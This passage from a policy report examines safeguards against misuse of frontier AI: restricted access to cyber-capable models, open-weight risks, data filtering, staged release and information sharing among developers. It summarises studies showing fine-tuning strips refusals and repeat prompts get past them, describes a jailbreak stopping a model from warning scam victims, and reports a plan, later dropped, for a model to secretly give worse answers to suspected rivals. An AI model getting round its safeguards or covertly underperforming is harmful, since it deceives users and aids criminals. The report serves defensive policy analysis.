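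Many Glasswing partners maintain software that others use, so their repairs also protect people without access to Mythos. A repair to a web browser, for example, protects the people who use it. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that giving 200 organisations a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry", but that would be true only if each organisation could protect only itself. This approach does much less for a hospital with its own old, badly configured systems.

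Restrictions are easiest to justify when the restricted model can do something that attackers can't get elsewhere. Log analysis doesn't meet this standard, since Hugging Face did it with a free model. The case for restricting exploit writing is stronger. In a test using known flaws in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test removed some of the browser's normal defences, so real attacks would succeed less often, but the gap between the models is large. Keeping that ability from the public gives defenders time to repair software before criminals have an equally good model. Once free models can do the same, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest people, and the developer should remove it.

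### Privacy

Monitoring accounts means storing and sometimes reading what customers write. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, warns that this monitoring could now lead to government access. It links Anthropic's 30-day storage to a White House order on sharing frontier models with the government. The link is weak, because the order concerned early access to models rather than customers' conversations. But the government could still learn what customers write, because Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant misuse and courts can demand stored records.

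Developers can reduce the intrusion by deleting data quickly and letting people read only what automated checks have flagged. In the base-rate example, about 100,000 honest accounts would still face review. OpenAI gives customers more choice by letting them keep their data private if they accept limits on the riskiest capabilities. That seems fair to a bank testing its own defences, but less fair to a journalist or lawyer whose innocent work looks suspicious.

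### Who decides

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that restricting a model leaves its developer with an advantage over everyone else. Howard would rather open up AI development, but he thought a company that wants to slow it down should also stop its own staff from using its best model.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to secretly give worse answers to people who appeared to be developing rival frontier models. It cited the risks of speeding up AI development, but the policy also protected its business. After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about a day and began openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had called the original plan "appalling", described the hacking and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated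 views. Unlike a ransomware filter, which mainly protects other people, a filter against competitors mainly protects the company or supports its view of how fast AI should advance.

Publishing the categories and telling users when a filter has triggered makes abuse of this power easier to spot. Selling a safeguarded version to everyone, as Anthropic did two months after announcing Mythos Preview, narrows the advantage for most work. Neither measure fully answers Howard's objection, because the developer can still use the unrestricted model for its own research.

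Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This would take some decisions away from companies, but it would give governments more power over who can use the models. Organisations outside the United States, such as a hospital in Manchester or a bank in Nairobi, have no vote on either Anthropic's rules or the US government's. The US government has already used its power over access to shut out foreigners for more than two weeks, and in September AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

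## Models whose weights are public

Once an organisation or a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, they can keep using it regardless of what the developer or a foreign government later decides. Defences against theft no longer matter, because anyone can download the weights. The developer's account controls and filters don't apply either, because a downloaded copy, like a stolen one, sends nothing to the developer.

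Companies that host open-weight models can add filters, but users can avoid the filters by running the same model elsewhere.

The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which people can remove cheaply. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 variations of each attack on each model. It looked for the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so although the scores show that their refusals failed, they don't show that the answers would have helped anyone do serious harm.

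Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

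### The argument that protecting closed models is futile

If criminals can download a capable model, protecting the closed ones may seem pointless. The argument has three premises:

1. Open models match today's closed models within months.
2. Models at that level are good enough for the crimes that people worry about.
3. Criminals who can't get into closed models will use open ones instead.

If all three are true, securing weights, vetting customers and filtering requests only delay the harm by a few months, while placing a considerable burden on honest users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) makes the milder argument that restrictions won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors and may favour large AI companies.

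### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between them. The best open models are Chinese, so these comparisons mostly compare a Chinese model with American ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for general ability and cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also made comparisons. AISI published its comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

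| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Open models in general | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
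| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

It isn't clear that open models lag further in cybersecurity than in general, since CAISI's comparison suggests they lag less. Estimates of the lag also depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

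Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show the same problem. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and it scored below both American models on a test of exploiting them, so the CyberGym result alone would understate the lag.

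All of these estimates support the premise that open models follow within months, but they don't show that this will continue. The gap in cybersecurity has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. However, AISI warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

### Whether they are good enough for crime

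For fraud, open models have been good enough for some time. For hacking, it depends on the target.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-documented case, because British and American government testers examined it days before its weights were due to be released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker with ten similar targets would have a 65% chance of at least one success if attempts were independent. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model started with access to it.

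Kimi K3 did much worse on a harder test of exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious kind of exploit lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Those results are from July, and GLM-5.3 has probably narrowed the gap since. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. All six together would cost less than the $10,000 budget of a lone professional hacker on RAND's scale.

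So the second premise is true of scams and of poorly defended networks. In the summer of 2026 it was false of the hardest software targets, though it is getting closer to true. There is less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but this doesn't measure how much its answers would help.

### Which models criminals choose

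RUSI observes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models, which could mean that criminals prefer them. If so, protecting closed models would deprive criminals of something they value.

But two of RUSI's main examples come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own customers, which could hardly have shown misuse of other companies' models. Another is the zero-day exploit that Google found in criminals' possession. Google did not identify the model behind the exploit, so the model could have been an open one.

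The underground trade in Claude and Gemini accounts is better evidence of what buyers prefer, because it doesn't depend on what a developer sees in its logs. Still, buyers may partly be paying for access to hardware, since a heavily discounted account is much cheaper than renting enough chips to run a large open model.

Some evidence suggests that criminals and spies are using open tools. Axios reported that in August 2026 the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't establish which model the attackers used.

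Criminals made these choices while closed models were fairly easy to reach. If access became much harder, many would presumably switch, as the futility argument predicts. But the argument holds only if they would also lose very little by switching, and the prices they pay now suggest that some would lose a fair amount.

### What defenders can do with the time

A six-month lag between closed models and public ones gives defenders a lead with every new model. By the time criminals can download the equivalent of January's best closed model, defenders have July's. Defenders would lose that lead if criminals could steal or freely misuse each closed model on release. Protecting closed models therefore keeps attackers months behind for as long as the lag lasts, so the futility argument understates its value.

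The value of the lead depends on how quickly defenders can act. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws within two months. A browser maker can send fixes to most of its users in much less than six months, but a water utility may not complete one round of updates in that time.

The Firefox result shows a weakness that giving defenders a head start doesn't remove. GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A model only has to work out what each fix repairs, so when defenders find more flaws, attackers get more fixes to study. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

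Biology may be the hardest case. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years even if all goes well. If so, a few months' lead would be far too short for defenders to prepare, which makes it more important to keep such abilities out of open models.

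### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is much less to recover.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them. The screening took less than 1% as much computation as training. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents, with no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

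The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The models still knew little about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two high-end chips. That would cost about $100 at the chip rental price assumed earlier in discussing stolen weights, and a well-funded group could spend a thousand times as much.

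Filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the abstract could read it without a model. A second safeguard reduced this weakness, but none of their combinations of safeguards withstood every attack.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on medical exams but kept its scores in biology and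 other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

A company may want to sell a model with the dangerous knowledge to vetted customers and publish one without it. With ordinary filtering it would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method called GRAM that needs only one. It adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is

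h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is one module, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. One of the modules is a large general-purpose core that is always on. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights.

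In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. In that case, the reduced model predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% may overstate how much knowledge of those subjects remained, because Roland and colleagues suspect that small models' progress on any subject is mostly learning ordinary language.

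GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but those attempts used only half a million tokens, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The largest model had 5 billion weights, and the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can hack. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

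All these methods work best for knowledge that a model can lack and still be useful, which may include detailed virology. They work less well for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming, because a developer could hardly publish a useful coding model without knowledge of how software fails. They won't work against fraud, because a scammer needs little more than fluent writing.

### Testing and staged release

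A developer can't withdraw published weights, so it has to test for dangerous abilities before release. It should also test the model without its refusals, since users can remove them. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of an open Swiss model test a version stripped of its refusals alongside the normal one, in five languages, and their head of safety recommends whether to release the model. They also give early access to a commercial security company, a cyber-defence centre in the Swiss defence ministry, and the government laboratory that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

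Testers can use automated tasks, expert attackers, or trials that compare people working with and without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says the field's methods are immature, partly because testers often don't disclose enough for others to check their work. A model stripped of dangerous knowledge may also pass these tests but regain that knowledge if someone trains it further. If a model's training data was filtered, testers should try to restore the missing knowledge.

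The government assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. It was useful as a warning but left almost no time to act on a bad result. Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks this would have to include China, which depends on China and the United States agreeing on rules.

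*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against treating models as simply open or closed, and staged release is one option in between. Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones.

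Two weeks gives defenders little time. Someone has to write the security updates first, and a company that installs updates once a month has slightly less than an even chance of doing so in any given two weeks. Glasswing's partners had two months before a similar model went on general sale, and that model came with safeguards. A longer first stage on a hosted service would give defenders more time and let the developer watch for misuse. The developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

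### Duties on hosts

Lawmakers could require websites that distribute models to check for dangerous uploads, block models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, or keep records of who uploaded what. Such rules would make misuse less convenient, but there is little evidence of how much they would reduce it. A ban on the altered models would need an exception for safety testers, who use them for the reasons just given.

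Companies that rent out chips may be better placed to help, because a large model has to run somewhere and they know who is paying. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice cover these problems. Police can ask OpenAI for a suspect's conversations, but if the suspect used a downloaded model, they would need to find the machine that ran it. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine.

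### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models. They conceded that developers lose control of weights on release, but argued that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect. Many of the signatories make money from open models or the hardware that runs them, though that doesn't make them wrong.

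The argument that public weights allow scrutiny is strong. Hossain and colleagues could measure how easily safeguards can be removed only because they had the weights, and AISI needs weights for some of its safety research. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous models, because a developer could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one to investigate its break-in after closed services refused to help. The letter's signatories think defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The signatories could be right about software and Amodei about biology, because a software maker can fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can protect a population without immunity from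 a new virus that quickly.

Competition keeps prices down. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. A budget of $10,000 would cover 800 of these tasks with Claude or about 36,000 with DeepSeek. That difference could decide whether a university or health ministry in a poor country can afford to use AI at all, but criminals benefit from the lower price too.

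A country without the money to train a frontier model can also adapt an open one to its own language and keep its data at home. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, according to a foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report. A government that relies on a closed model can suddenly lose access to it, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw a model that has been downloaded, which makes open models useful to governments such as Ukraine's but also dangerous, because a criminal gang can't be cut off from them either.

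American policy has leaned towards openness. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights immediately. By August 2026 the Trump administration seemed to be considering regulation. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warn that safety rules could lead to regulatory capture by protecting the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would benefit from limits on open models, although Amodei says the company has never advocated banning them. He also points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them.

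A testing rule that exempted less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would preserve most of these benefits. Translating public documents or helping a clinic with its records doesn't require a model that can write browser exploits. The difficult decisions concern the few open models near the frontier, because the same ability that lets a security team understand an attack may also let someone else carry one out.

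## Sharing between developers and with their governments

Developers of closed models can make it harder to move from one closed service to the next, though they can do little about a criminal who downloads an open model. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's copying, Zhipu's employees turned partly to another American company's model. A warning from Anthropic might have helped that company catch them sooner.

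### What developers can share

How widely a developer can share something depends on how quickly it goes out of date and what would happen if it leaked.

| Kind of information | Who benefits | How long it stays useful | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices, such as ways to restrict access to weights | Every developer, and companies that host models | Often years | Small for general methods, larger for details of one company's network |
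| Indicators of an attacker, such as network addresses, payment cards and stolen keys | Other developers, banks and online platforms | Hours to weeks | The attacker learns what to change, and innocent people may lose their privacy |
| Jailbreaks and other flaws | Developers whose models have the same weakness | Until each developer fixes it | Criminals can use it at once |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Governments, software makers and other developers | Months, until other models catch up | Attackers learn which models are worth stealing |
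| Incident reports | Authorities, victims and companies with similar systems | Days as a warning, years as a lesson | Attackers learn of unrepaired weaknesses; the company may face lawsuits |

As a rough illustration, if a gang replaced a fifth of its accounts every day, 80% of the accounts on a shared list would still be in use after one day, 21% after a week and 0.1% after a month. Some resellers of Claude access replaced banned accounts within hours, so a real list could go out of date faster. A description of the gang's methods should stay useful for longer, because changing methods is harder than opening new accounts.

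Jailbreaks are the hardest to share safely. Another developer needs the exact text to test it on its own model, but a criminal would want the same text. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120. Jailbreaks are therefore best shared within a small group, though developers can publish general advice about login keys.

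Sharing a defence is often safer than sharing the attack. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body where leading AI developers share information on threats and practices.

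### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as the same. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

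Suppose a developer discovers that someone is copying its weights. Cutting the connection and cancelling the intruder's credentials are incident response. Notifying the authorities is incident reporting. Later warning competitors about the flaw that let the intruder in is information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a badly designed reporting duty can discourage sharing. A company may not tell other companies about a near miss if doing so means it must also file an official report. A short deadline can also produce unreliable reports when investigators don't yet know what happened, and a duty to report doesn't ensure that the authority receiving the reports has enough staff to respond.

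These are sensible concerns, though they also suit an industry body whose members would have to do the reporting. The problem with short deadlines seems fairly easy to solve, since a law can require a brief notice of what the company knows and allow more time for the analysis.

### How the FMF system works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the members could exchange. On 28 March 2025 the FMF announced that all its members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement.

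Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about the people responsible, their methods and technical traces of their activity.
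- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking.

Members can use the information they receive only for listed purposes, which include detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. For example, a company could train its model to resist a jailbreak shared by a competitor, but it couldn't use the accompanying details to plan a sales campaign.

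By February 2026 the members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols with each other, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. The FMF did not say how many items members shared or how often anyone acted on them.

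In April the sharing extended to distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls this an announcement by the companies. That seems too strong, because only OpenAI confirmed the Hindustan Times account, which otherwise relies on unnamed sources. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

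Distillation is a favourable case for cooperation because all three companies lose money from it. US officials reportedly estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A company loses much less when a competitor's customer is a fraudster.

### Following one fraud ring

Suppose company A bans 300 accounts belonging to a romance-scam ring. Its investigators have the ring's network addresses and payment details, a jailbreak that stops the model from warning victims, and several API keys stolen from a software firm. They also have thousands of messages from the victims.

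Company A first has to decide what it can share under the FMF agreement. Ordinary fraud is not among the severe risks the agreement mainly addresses, so the scam probably doesn't qualify. The jailbreak qualifies as a vulnerability, and the stolen keys qualify as a threat because the ring used them without authorisation. The accounts that the ring opened and paid for are harder to classify. Company A might argue that the ring manipulated the model through them, but its lawyers could reasonably disagree.

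It then removes the victims' messages and sends the rest through the FMF's confidential system. Company B tries the jailbreak on its own model, finds that it works, and starts training a classifier to block it. It also searches its accounts for the same addresses and cards, and gets 40 matches.

Company B shouldn't ban all 40 automatically, because some may belong to honest people who bought access from the same reseller as the ring. Its investigators review the accounts' activity and ban 32 of them. They also find that the ring has been paying with a second set of cards, and tell company A, which then finds ten more accounts on its own service.

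If company A's lawyers take a week to approve the first message, most of the accounts may no longer be active. The message would be worth sending even then, because the jailbreak would probably still work.

The ring can now move to a company outside the FMF or download a model, and it still has its dating profiles and bank accounts. Company A has to tell the dating sites, banks and police separately, much as OpenAI passed on its findings about the Poipet network. Those messages may do more good against this kind of crime than anything sent through the FMF.

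### Antitrust law

Competition law makes companies wary of exchanging information with competitors, because companies can use such exchanges to fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. But FDD points out that the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices.

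Evidence of distillation can easily fall into that exception. To show that a group of accounts is copying a model, a developer may need to reveal how much the accounts use it, what they pay and which reseller supplied them. If all six members then agreed to refuse that reseller, the agreement might also look like a boycott. It is safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself whether to refuse the reseller.

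The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the US cybersecurity agency CISA) gives companies more protection. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with each other. It also keeps what they tell the government out of public-records requests, preserves their trade secrets, and limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity.

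The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A stolen API key fits these terms well. A prompt that gets a model to discuss a virus fits less well, and so does a list of paying customers who may be copying a model. FDD wants Congress to explicitly include AI companies in the law, and it wants the two antitrust agencies to issue new guidance on distillation.

The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress in June for guidance on antitrust law and on export controls, which can restrict giving technical information to foreigners. He also asked when the government might have to publish what companies tell it voluntarily (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

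The 2015 law has repeatedly come close to expiring, and it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal because of concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

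### Privacy, secrets and outsiders

A shared list of suspects may include people who have done nothing wrong. If one company bans a customer by mistake and five others rely on its judgment, the customer could lose access to most of the leading models without knowing why. Each company should check its own evidence before it bans anyone, and a company that discovers it made a mistake should tell the others.

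A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that appear on both of their lists while learning very little about the rest. Company B in the example could find its 40 matches without seeing the addresses of company A's other suspects. The method doesn't show whether a matched suspect is guilty.

Commercial secrets are harder to protect, because a useful warning often shows how a company detects abuse or where its safeguards have failed. The FMF restricts how recipients can use that information, but they will still know it.

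Companies may fear their government as much as their competitors. Amazon's report of a jailbreak seems to have led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, and Amazon and Anthropic are both FMF members. Whether or not the report went through the FMF, the suspension gives developers a reason to hesitate before telling others about flaws in their own models.

The FMF also leaves out some important companies. xAI was not among the six members that Meserole listed in June, yet its Grok 4.5 was by far the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison. The FMF planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May. Whether Chinese developers could take part in something similar is a separate and harder question.

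A much larger group has proposed its own system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of an alliance led by NVIDIA published the plans on 4 August, with the backing of over 120 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and independent governors would prevent any one company from controlling the findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks near misses would be the most valuable part because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tried something forbidden and failed.

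A group of 120 is better suited to sharing general lessons than jailbreaks that still work. For example, SAFE could tell its members that agents tend to misuse a certain kind of login, while the FMF's smaller group could share the prompts that cause the misuse.

### Channels to the US government

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries already have an ISAC, through which companies warn each other and the government about attacks. But in February 2026, a senior CISA official said there was no timeline for setting up the AI-ISAC, according to FDD.

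The government has moved faster on software flaws. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws found with AI tools. It checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates, which matters when many people are scanning the same software with similar models. Government and industry engineers then decide which flaws are most urgent, and the clearinghouse passes the information to software makers and helps distribute the fixes. It uses an existing disclosure platform from Carnegie Mellon University, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. Participation is voluntary, and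 SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a coordinating body that does not tell companies to fix flaws.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. That would be useful, because AI tools are finding them faster than many organisations can repair them. But Gold Eagle is not meant for reports of attacks in progress, and the fraud ring's accounts would have no obvious place in it.

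Pooling unrepaired flaws also creates a target for attackers. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of this in July, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in the next financial year. In November the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems. IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) says the bureau has not confirmed whether the intruder took any data. The bureau is separate from Gold Eagle, but companies will probably consider the breach when deciding whether to hand over their worst flaws.

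The same executive order asked agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme by 1 August. Developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still not public in mid-July.

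Some testing was already happening under older agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have arranged for the government's model testers at CAISI to evaluate their models. Asia Society reports that in June officials told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The pause must have been partial or brief, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

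Hersman and Meserole disagree about whether the government needs another body. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the answer, but the AI-ISAC's lack of progress supports his point.

Better channels wouldn't necessarily have prepared officials for Mythos. Meserole told Congress that the model's abilities were roughly on trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on a well-known software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. The forecast was public, so officials could have read it without any confidential sharing, although they couldn't have learned from a software engineering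 score exactly what the model could break into.

By November, a White House AI task force was working on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. At a meeting on 12 November, it also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It had not adopted any rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). CISA, the agency that normally works with such organisations, was not on the task force, and experts said its absence could hinder the group's work (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

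Representative Ro Khanna raised the theft of model weights in letters in September 2026. A letter from one member of Congress can draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't create a duty to report.

### Duties to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require reports from frontier developers, but the laws differ in what they cover.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice that many of them have signed, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

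California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang stole a frontier model, the developer might have no duty to report the theft under that provision until someone was hurt.

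New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws require information to be sent to an authority, but they do not ensure that other companies at risk are warned. If criminals steal one company's weights through a flaw in widely used software, its competitors need to know within hours. An authority could comply with the law by receiving the report on the fifth day and filing it, without alerting them.

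### Whether sharing works

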